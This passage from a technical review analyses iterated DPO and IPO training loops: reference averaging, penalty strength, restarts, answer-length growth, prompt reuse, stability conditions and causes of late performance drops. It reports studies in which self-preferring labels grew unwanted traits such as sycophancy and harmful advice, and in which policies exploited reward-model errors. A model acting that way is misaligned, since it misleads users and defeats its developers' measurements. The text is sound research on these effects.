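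The runs with 30% and 70% flipped labels allow a rough check for other causes, because their preferences are equally strong but opposite. If nothing else affected quality, the two win rates should average about 50% in each round. They average 51.1%, 51.1% and 48.0%, so about three points of the loss in round three seem to occur whether or not most labels are flipped. The win rate of the run with uninformative labels also fell by a point in that round. These differences are small, and Fu and Xue don't report how much the plain loop varies between training runs.

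### Averaging the reference

As a remedy, Fu and Xue average the weights of the starting model and all later models, and use the result as the next reference. In the simple version, every model counts equally. If two rounds have moved the weights equally far in the same direction, the average of the three models lies halfway between the first and the last. This is roughly $\alpha=\tfrac12$, although averaging weights isn't exactly the same as mixing probabilities. Meta's team also used a moving average as the reference for its social chatbot, but didn't report a comparison with a full reset.

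With 10% of labels flipped, the simple average gave win rates of 62.4% in round two and 63.7% in round three, so the late drop disappeared. Its length-controlled win rate in round three was 31.6%, against 23.4% for the plain loop. The version in the table does better still. It learns a weight for each model so that the averaged model favors the winning answers, and an entropy term keeps it from relying on a single model. The round-three win rate was 63.0% without the entropy term, 68.4% at the term's best setting, and 64.8% when the term was too strong. Fu and Xue chose the setting by these same win rates, so the 68.4% is probably somewhat optimistic.

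Averaging the reference raised the round-three win rate by 8.7 points with 10% of labels flipped and by 6.9 points with none flipped, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on added noise. The averaged reference also does more than slow the policy down. Slowing it down would help when the labels are mostly wrong and hurt when they are right, but the averaged version did better in both cases.

A more direct way to deal with wrong labels is to correct the loss for the share that are flipped. In Fu and Xue's comparison, one such method, rDPO, reached 65.9% with 10% of labels flipped, which is better than the simple average but worse than the learned one. In practice, developers would have to estimate that share first, and real labelling errors are rarely random.

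### When the penalty is too weak

Nan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for three rounds with 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts per round, and repeated each experiment three times. Their baseline is the mirror-descent method INPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries, its average win rate against an older GPT-4 fell from 52.4% in round two to 50.8% in round three. This is weak evidence of a decline, because the drop was smaller than the standard deviation between the three runs (1.85 points) and INPO's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose in the same round, from 51.8% to 53.7% with GPT-4o mini as the judge. XPO, a variant of DPO that takes half its answers from the reference model, dipped on AlpacaEval 2 in round two and recovered in round three.

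The strength of the penalty had a much larger effect. The table gives Arena-Hard win rates after three rounds for INPO and for DENPO, the practical version of ENPO. The original model scored 36.4%.

| $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0075 | 2/3 | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| 0.00375 | 1/3 | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| 0.0019 | 1/3 | 38.7% | 51.4% |
| 0.0009 | 1/3 | 17.7% | 55.1% |

INPO's score drops by more than half between its last two rows, while $\alpha$ stays the same. With the weakest penalty, INPO ended up below the original model on all four of the study's measures in every run. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a drop this large and consistent.

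DENPO avoids this drop. It adds a term that makes the latest policy's own answers more probable, which keeps the next policy close to it. Like ENPO, it trains a second policy to supply opponents. With the weakest penalty, it improved from 53.0% in round two to 55.1% in round three. The two methods also differ in how many answers they sample and which pairs they keep, so the comparison doesn't show which difference prevents the drop.

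To match DENPO's compute, Nan and colleagues continued one INPO run to round six. Its Arena-Hard win rate fell from an earlier best of 51.8% to 33.8%, below the starting model's. On AlpacaEval 2 it fell from 54.0% to 45.6% but stayed above the starting model's 34.8%. This is the clearest late drop in any of these experiments, though it comes from a single run. Six rounds of 20,000 prompts make 120,000, and UltraFeedback has only about 64,000, so many prompts must have been repeated. That repetition, rather than instability, may have caused the drop.

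### Continuing or starting over

Roe and colleagues simulated users who prefer whatever the latest model writes by having the newest model's answer win every comparison. They first gave a model a trait by training it with DPO on 100 examples. In each later cycle, they trained on 40 to 160 new pairs, and GPT-4o mini scored how strongly the model expressed the trait in its answers to 12 everyday questions.

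When each cycle continued from the last checkpoint, superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone grew strongly, reaching an extreme in some runs. Cynicism about human nature grew moderately, and a tendency to give harmful advice hardly grew. Traits grew across a wide range of penalties and dataset sizes.

When Roe and colleagues restarted from the original model each cycle, the trait grew in only one setup, which used 600 pairs per cycle and a constant learning rate, and it stopped growing after the second cycle. A likely reason is that a restarted model begins every cycle back at the original, and a short training run can move it only a limited distance. A model that continues from the last checkpoint adds each cycle's distance to the previous ones.

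As long as the newest model shows more of the trait than its opponent, the labels reward showing more of it, and training increases it. The growth therefore comes from the labels rather than from accumulated error. The optimism trait also grew when the losing answers came from the model two cycles back instead of the original model. Continuing from the last checkpoint was not enough by itself to produce growth. The researchers found no significant growth when they repeatedly trained a single model to imitate documents it had written, without preference pairs.

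A developer who checks only whether the answers still make sense might miss the change. Coherence scores usually stayed high, but in an example that Roe and colleagues examined closely, the average sentence was very short by the fourth cycle. Coherence fell sharply in only three runs on the optimism trait, all with weak penalties and many pairs (two at $\tau=0.025$ and one at $\tau=0.05$).

Restarts also worked best in the four-round RLHF study by Wolf and colleagues, but in that study the reward model preserved progress between rounds. In Roe and colleagues' setup, only the newest answers preserve it, so a restart can also discard improvements that the developer wants to keep. Roe and colleagues measured unwanted traits and coherence but not whether the model became more useful, so their results don't show how much improvement a restart would lose.

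### Longer answers

The studies from 2024 had already found a side effect that a rising win rate can hide. Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model for three rounds with labels from a larger reward model. Its answers on AlpacaEval 2 averaged about 1,400 characters at the start and 5,600 at the end, with a lot of meaningless repetition. It won 57.6% of comparisons with GPT-4, but only 45.5% after the correction for length. (Their text gives the corrected figure as 12%, which appears to be the gap between the two numbers in their table.)

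They then added a length term to the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\tau\,h_\pi(y_w,y_l)+0.02\,\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\Big),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. If the winner is 100 tokens longer than the loser, the new term equals 2, and the pair's pull at the start of the round is only about a quarter as strong as usual. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, the pull is about 1.8 times as strong. Long answers can still win, but the model learns less from them. The researchers left out the term in round one, so that answers could grow to around 2,000 characters, the typical length for top models at the time. The length then stayed near that level, and the length-controlled win rate reached 50.5%.

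Other tests show less progress over the rounds, so whether this loop was still improving in round three depends on the test. On Arena-Hard, a model trained with ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset had a win rate of 22.1%, higher than the models trained for three rounds with the penalty (20.7%) or without it (18.1%). Even with the penalty, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 73.7% after round one to 65.8% after round three. The penalized model did better on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions.

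To find the source of the extra length, Shen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B for a single round, keeping the prompts and ranking model the same and changing only which model had written the answers. Its responses averaged 1,623 characters after training on other models' answers and 2,198, or 35% more, after training on its own. The length-controlled win rate also rose, from 20.8% to 23.7%, so on-policy answers improved quality as well as adding length.

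Shen and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because two answers from the same model are often nearly identical. In that case, the ranking model can't reliably rank them, but DPO still pushes their probabilities apart, and the gradient can be too large for such a small difference. Even a slight bias toward longer answers in the ranking model could decide many of these close cases.

They changed the loss so that it takes more account of whether the reference agrees with the label. Let $s_\pi$ be the log-odds that policy $\pi$ gives the winner over the loser, and $s_{\text{ref}}$ the same quantity under the reference. DPO compares $s_\pi$ with $s_{\text{ref}}$. Their version compares it with a larger multiple:

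$$-\log\sigma\Big(\tau\big(s_\pi-(1+\nu)\,s_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big),\qquad \nu>0.$$

A pair now pulls harder if the reference already favored the winner, and less hard if it favored the loser. This makes the model less sensitive to doubtful labels, but it could also make concentration worse. With two answers, exact training and a reference that developers reset every round, the log-odds follow

$$x_{t+1}=(1+\nu)\,x_t+\frac{\operatorname{logit}(p)}{\tau}.$$

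Each round also multiplies what earlier rounds built up, as if $\alpha$ were greater than 1, which doesn't happen in ordinary DPO with resets. Real training stops well short of the exact solution, and Shen and colleagues report state-of-the-art results for their full recipe on three chat benchmarks. But a method that controls length in the first few rounds may not be safe in a loop that runs for many more.

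### Running out of prompts

Pang and colleagues could check final answers without error because GSM8K comes with solutions. In each of four rounds, they sampled 30 solutions to each of its roughly 7,500 training problems, and they always ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one. Accuracy rose by less each round: 17.5 points, then 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5.

They attribute the shrinking gains to the fixed set of problems. A model that already solves most of its training problems makes few mistakes to learn from. In the last two rounds they raised the sampling temperature to make answers more varied, hoping to get enough wrong ones. They didn't test whether new problems would help. By round four the policy had not collapsed to a single answer per problem, since a majority vote over 32 samples still raised accuracy from 81.6% to 88.7%.

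Two features of this loop may have protected it from a drop. In each round, the researchers used 1,000 held-out problems to decide when to stop training. They also added a term to the loss that rewards the probability of the winning solution itself. Without this term, one round reached 61.8% instead of 73.1%, and the winning solutions became less probable during training. Both comparisons cover only one round, so they don't show what the term does in later rounds.

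Training on new answers from an updated model helps more than additional training on old ones. Pang and colleagues reached 78.0% with two rounds, but 74.8% with one round on twice as many pairs. Liu, Zhou and colleagues gained almost nothing from extra passes over their first dataset. Shen and colleagues kept the total number of pairs constant and found that spreading them over more rounds gave a higher peak and more stable training. These results don't show how long the gains last once the prompts start to repeat.

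Chen, Pan and colleagues report the longest relevant run. Their language model expands a short request into a detailed prompt, a frozen image generator draws the picture, and a vision-language model compares pictures from five versions of the prompt. The best and worst versions become a DPO pair. GPT-4o then judges the resulting images against those of DALL·E 3. For one of the image generators, six rounds of training raised the average win rate from 40% to 51%.

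All measures improved steadily for six rounds. After that, image quality and aesthetics declined, while the match between image and request kept improving. The training set had about 60,000 requests and each round used 10,000, so round seven was the first to reuse requests. Chen, Pan and colleagues suggest that this repetition caused overfitting and that a larger set could extend the gains. They didn't test this, and the scores used in training could also explain the decline. In the general version of their system, two of the three scores measure the match with the request, one measures image quality and none measures aesthetics. Continued training on the total of these scores could therefore improve the match while making images less attractive, even if no requests were repeated.

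*BideDPO* (2025), which applies iterated DPO to an image generator, describes a similar pattern, with improvement up to round three and a slight decline in round four. It suggests that the self-generated data had become narrower and reflected the scoring model's quirks. The self-judged DICE runs also reused their prompts and got worse in round three.

Developers can easily generate new prompts. Shen and colleagues had the model write its own, modelled on existing ones. In a one-round test, the length-controlled win rate was 26.0% with these prompts and 23.7% with the originals, so generated prompts can be at least as useful as collected ones. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (Jiao, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used about 800,000 generated math problems and 790,000 from an existing collection. The labels came first from GPT-4o's answers and later from the model's own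 majority votes. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 58.3% to 68.6%. Starting with GPT-4o's labels worked better than the reverse order, but only the first stage had an outside judge, and the total gain doesn't separate the effect of new problems from that of better labels. None of these studies tested whether repeated prompts cause the late drops, which would require two long loops that differ only in whether the prompts are new.

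## Whether the stability conditions account for the measured drops

Nearly every published loop runs outside the conditions that guarantee convergence, including loops that improved in every round. Violating those conditions therefore can't by itself explain why other loops got worse. The measured drops point more often to imperfect judges, reused prompts and noisy labels than to the oscillation or collapse that the theory describes.

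### Where published recipes fall

The most common recipe resets the reference every round, takes all answers from the latest model and uses $\tau=0.1$. Because $\alpha=1$, it does not meet Chen and colleagues' convergence condition, whatever people's preferences are.

For other recipes, the preferences matter. In a symmetric three-answer cycle, where each answer beats the next with probability $\tfrac12+a$, the norm of $P-\tfrac12$ is $a\sqrt3$. The IPO loop must then settle if

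$$a<\frac{2\tau(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt3\,\lambda},$$

and it is unstable near the even split if

$$a>\frac{\tau\sqrt{3(1-\alpha^2)}}{\lambda}.$$

With a fixed reference, $\tau=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$, these limits are 0.115 and 0.173.

The table converts the limits into the probability that each answer beats the next. All rows have $\lambda=1$. Three come from *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024), which trained a small language model for up to 42 rounds, far longer than any other experiment discussed here.

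| Recipe | $\alpha$ | $\tau$ | Must settle below | Unstable above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference reset every round | 1 | 0.1 | no guarantee | 50% |
| Equal average of past models, as in Fu and Xue | about 1/2 | 0.1 | 55.8% | 65.0% |
| Fixed reference | 0 | 0.1 | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| INPO, Nan and colleagues | 2/3 | 0.0075 | 50.3% | 51.0% |
| INPO, *COMAL*, stronger penalty | 2/3 | 0.01 | 50.4% | 51.3% |
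| INPO, *COMAL*, weaker penalty | 2/3 | 0.002 | 50.1% | 50.3% |
| Iterated IPO, *COMAL* | 1 | 0.002 | no guarantee | 50% |

With penalties as weak as those in the INPO rows, exact training would oscillate under almost any cycle. These limits apply to IPO-style losses. DPO has no guarantee at $\lambda=1$ and becomes unstable at a quarter of the margin $a$.

### What a failed guarantee predicts

A loop that meets the convergence condition is guaranteed to converge, but one that fails it may or may not converge. At $\alpha=1$, for example, a loop with a consistent ranking and a loop with a symmetric cycle both fail the condition, but the first converges to the best answer and the second never converges.

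The experiments by Fu and Xue show that the three parameters predict little on their own. With the same $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and $\tau$, their plain loop kept improving on clean labels but got worse in round three when 10% of the labels were flipped. Flipping labels also weakens any cycle, so if cycling had caused the drop, the run with clean labels should have dropped more.

A recipe's stated parameters can also be misleading because training rarely reaches the exact optimum. Suppose a round covers only a share $s$ of the distance, in log probability, between the current policy and that optimum. Substituting this partial step into the IPO update shows that the round acts like an exact one with

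$$\alpha'=1-s(1-\alpha),\qquad \tau'=\frac{\tau}{s}.$$

With a fixed reference, $\tau=0.1$ and $s=0.1$, the loop behaves as if $\alpha$ were 0.9 and $\tau$ were 1. The guarantee still ends at $a=0.115$, but no symmetric three-answer cycle is unstable any more, even one in which each answer always beats the next.

In practice, a training round may move the policy only a very small part of the way to its target. At $\tau=0.002$, IPO's target margin of $1/(2\tau)$ is 250, so fitting a pair exactly would multiply the winner's odds over the loser by $e^{250}$. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues trained for three passes over each round's data at a low learning rate, which probably covered little of that distance. They also prove that INPO converges if its steps are small enough. Even with the stronger penalty, their steps were about 15,000 times larger than the theorem's limit, yet the win rate didn't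 start falling until after about 30 rounds.

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) prove in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that online IPO with single gradient steps and a fixed reference converges if $\tau\ge G^2/m$. Here $G$ bounds how fast the policy changes with its parameters, and $m$ sets a minimum size for the gradient when the policy is far from optimal. They say only that training may be unstable below this value of $\tau$. With noisy comparisons, their theorem also requires the number of comparisons per step to keep growing, but most published loops collect about the same number each round.

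### Why collapse alone doesn't lower the win rate

Suppose the same judge labels the pairs and evaluates the model, and its preferences are strongly transitive. Then the best answer does at least as well as any other answer against every opponent. With exact training and a reset reference, each round shifts probability toward higher-ranked answers, so the win rate against a fixed opponent can't fall.

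In the earlier example of two answers, 60% of people prefer the first and IPO resets the reference at $\tau=0.1$. Over four rounds, the policy's win rate against the even split it started from rises from 50% to 52.3%, 53.8%, 54.5% and 54.8%. The gains shrink as the policy collapses, but the win rate never drops.

A falling win rate therefore usually needs another explanation. The evaluator may disagree with the labelling judge, for instance because the judge favors long answers. Some labels may be wrong, or there may be too few comparisons to average out chance errors, which then carry over into the next reference model.

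A drop can still occur without any of these if preferences are consistent but not strongly transitive. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. With exact IPO, $\alpha=\lambda=1$, $\tau=0.1$ and equal starting probabilities, the loop runs as follows.

| Round | A | B | C | Wins against the starting model | Wins against the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
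| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50.0% | – |
| 1 | 34% | 64% | 2% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| 2 | 56% | 44% | 0.1% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| 3 | 78% | 22% | below 0.1% | 58.1% | 52.2% |
| 4 | 90% | 10% | below 0.1% | 57.3% | 51.3% |

B gains first because it beats C very often. Once C is gone, A gains because it beats B. Each model beats the one before it, but the win rate against the starting model falls from the second round on because A beats C less often than B does. A developer who tracked only that win rate would think the loop was getting worse.

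Real models show hints of this pattern. When Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues compared the best model from each method, INPO with the weaker penalty beat INPO with the stronger penalty 53.8% of the time. But the weaker-penalty model beat the starting model only 73.7% of the time, while the stronger-penalty model beat it 77.0% of the time. The difference is small, so it could partly be chance.

### Forty-two rounds with one judge

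*COMAL* is the closest existing test of long-run behavior. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B on UltraFeedback prompts, split into six sets of about 10,000. Each round used one set, so 42 rounds made seven passes over the prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote five answers, and an 8-billion-parameter preference model picked the best and the worst. The same preference model then evaluated the results on new prompts, so disagreement between judges can't be the cause of a drop.

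Iterated IPO improved fastest at first but fell behind the other methods after one pass, while its answers quickly got longer. Both INPO runs declined after five passes, and the one with the weaker penalty had already stalled between the second and fourth. The researchers suspected that INPO had converged or overfitted. Convergence could explain a plateau but not a continuing fall. Overfitting is a better explanation, since by then training had covered every prompt five times. The evaluation can't rule out a cycle or the kind of decline in the table above, because it compared each model with a fixed set of opponents and not with its predecessors.

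Their own method, COMAL, kept improving until the sixth pass. It follows INPO until progress stalls and only then resets the reference. The ideal version waits to reset until the policy has reached the equilibrium of the penalized game. In theory, for the cycle with $a=1/6$ and $\tau=0.1$, resetting the reference every round makes a small displacement from the even split grow by 39% per round, while waiting for equilibrium before each reset makes it shrink by 28% per reset. The experiment can't isolate the effect of reset timing, because the researchers also raised $\tau$ from 0.002 to 0.01 at the first reset.

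Tiapkin and colleagues use a similar idea. They keep the original reference and add a penalty on distance from a second, slowly moving copy of the policy. This removes their lower limit on $\tau$.

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues also tested the methods on an invented preference cycle in which B beats A 90% of the time, C beats B 90% of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time. Iterated DPO jumped between policies that each gave a single answer nearly every time, and iterated IPO cycled too. The theory predicts both results. INPO settled, but not at the equilibrium of the unpenalized game.

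### What each explanation should look like

The four main explanations for a drop predict different results when a developer tests each model on new prompts.

| Explanation | Judge used in training | Outside judge | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | prefers each model to the last, but not to all earlier ones | similar, if its preferences have the same cycle | answers that had disappeared come back |
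| Collapse | scores rise, then level off | similar, if it agrees with the training judge | entropy falls and successive policies get closer |
| Over-optimization | scores rise | scores fall | the gap between the judges widens |
| Overfitting or noise | scores fall | scores fall | scores on reused prompts may still rise, and results vary between runs |

**Over-optimization** has the clearest evidence. *RiboPO* (2025) is the most direct comparison of a fixed and a reset reference over several rounds, although it uses DPO to design RNA sequences that fold into a target shape instead of to generate text. With a fixed reference, the designs had an average free energy of about −35 kcal/mol. Resetting the reference each round lowered this to −48, which counts as more stable. But the TM-score, which measures how well the designs match the target shape, fell to 0.16, from 0.24 or 0.29 depending on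 the version of fixed-reference training. Resetting the reference let the policy optimize the stability measure further, which worsened the match to the target shape.

Nan and colleagues found that INPO's Arena-Hard score fell sharply once the long-run penalty $\tau(1-\alpha)$ dropped below 0.0025, which may have a similar explanation. The evaluator wasn't the reward model that labelled the pairs, so a policy that moved further could have exploited more of that reward model's errors. But each round also pushed the policy harder, and the scores alone can't separate the two effects.

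Wolf and colleagues directly measured the gap between two reward models' scores in their iterated RLHF runs. They also compared the full distributions of those scores, because averages can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring answers. In every round, the distributions moved apart again once the policy was far from its starting point.

**Overfitting or noise** fits several of the late drops. Both judges gave Fu and Xue's third-round model lower scores. The INPO runs in *COMAL* got worse once prompts repeated, as did other loops, such as that of Chen, Pan and colleagues. *COMAL* also lacks a matching loop with new prompts, so the link between repeated prompts and the drops remains a correlation.

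**Collapse** has less support as a cause of drops, partly because few studies measure variety. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) ran up to six rounds of DPO on a model that describes another model's internal activations in words. Gains shrank each round. The model still gave different descriptions for different inputs, but each description became more repetitive. Repetition within an answer can lower quality even when answers differ across prompts.

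**Cycles** are a plausible cause because judges do produce cyclic preferences, but none of these experiments with language models shows that cycles caused a drop. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, found that asking a judge about separate criteria reduces cycles but doesn't eliminate them. Fu and Xue report that with 30% of labels flipped, the gap in reward between winning and losing answers oscillated strongly during training, but this isn't evidence that earlier answers came back.

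### Three rounds are too few

The theorems describe what happens after many rounds, and the simulations by Chen and colleagues ran for 3,000, but most training experiments stop after three. With a reset reference and $\tau=0.1$, one turn of the cycle with $a=1/6$ near the even split takes about eight rounds under IPO and about five under DPO. Partial training makes the cycle slower. A three-round run could therefore show one rise and one fall without showing whether the old answers return.

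Collapse can happen faster. In the 60% example, one answer reaches 95% within three rounds of IPO. Researchers could detect this in a short run if they sampled several answers to each prompt.

The effect of $\alpha$ also takes time to appear. *TUR-DPO* (2026), which introduces a variant of DPO, compares a fixed reference with a moving-average reference within a single training run. Accuracy on GSM8K was 62.4% with the fixed reference and 62.8% with the moving average. A small difference is expected within one run, because $\alpha$ controls how much carries over from one round to the next.

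### An experiment that could separate the causes

A useful test would run for at least ten rounds and vary $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ independently, for example $\alpha=0$, 0.5 and 1 with $\lambda=0.5$ and 1. The loss uses only the difference in log probability between two answers, so for intermediate values of $\alpha$, developers can take a weighted average of this difference under the fixed and the latest model instead of averaging model weights. To set $\lambda$, they should draw both answers in each pair independently from the same mixture of the latest model and a frozen one, so that an answer's source doesn't determine its label.

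After each round, the researchers would need four measurements on held-out prompts:

- **Win rates between rounds.** With twelve rounds and the starting model, there are 78 pairs of models. The training judge and an outside judge should both compare them.
- **Variety.** Sampling 16 or more answers per prompt would show whether probability is concentrating on a few of them.
- **Movement.** The KL divergence between successive policies would show whether the loop is settling.
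- **Preferences for each prompt.** Repeated comparisons among a fixed set of answers would give an estimate of $P$. If the theory is right, answers should keep changing on prompts with strong cycles and settle on prompts with a consistent ranking.

Researchers could also use the last measurement to estimate $s$, how complete each round's training is, by comparing the actual change in log probability with the change that the exact IPO update predicts from $P$. They could then use the loop's effective $\alpha'$ and $\tau'$ in the stability conditions instead of the stated values.

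Two extra arms would test the other explanations. One would reuse the same prompts each round, while the main runs would use new ones. The other would flip a known share of labels. At 10,000 new prompts per round, the main runs would need 120,000 for twelve rounds, nearly twice as many as UltraFeedback contains.

Each setting also needs several runs with different random seeds. Nan and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.85 points between INPO runs. With that much variation, detecting a two-point difference between two settings 80% of the time takes about 14 runs of each, while a five-point difference takes three or four. Roe and colleagues also found that whether a trait grows can depend on the seed. When they repeated runs of supervised fine-tuning in which a trait had grown, changing only the random seed after the first model, sycophancy grew again in five of ten runs and superstitious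 optimism in none of ten. They found DPO less fragile across settings but didn't report the same repeated-seed test for it.

The experiment would require substantial but manageable compute for a small model. A round in *COMAL* took about five hours on eight GPUs. At that rate, running six combinations of $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ with four seeds each, for twelve rounds per seed, would take about 60 days on one eight-GPU machine, not counting the extra arms and evaluations.

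Existing studies cover parts of this design. *COMAL* runs for enough rounds but uses one judge for both labels and evaluation. Wolf and colleagues evaluate with a separate judge and use up to eight seeds, but they study RLHF for four rounds. *RiboPO* compares fixed and reset references, and Roe and colleagues vary the penalty and track the spread of the output. None of them varies $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ independently over ten or more rounds.
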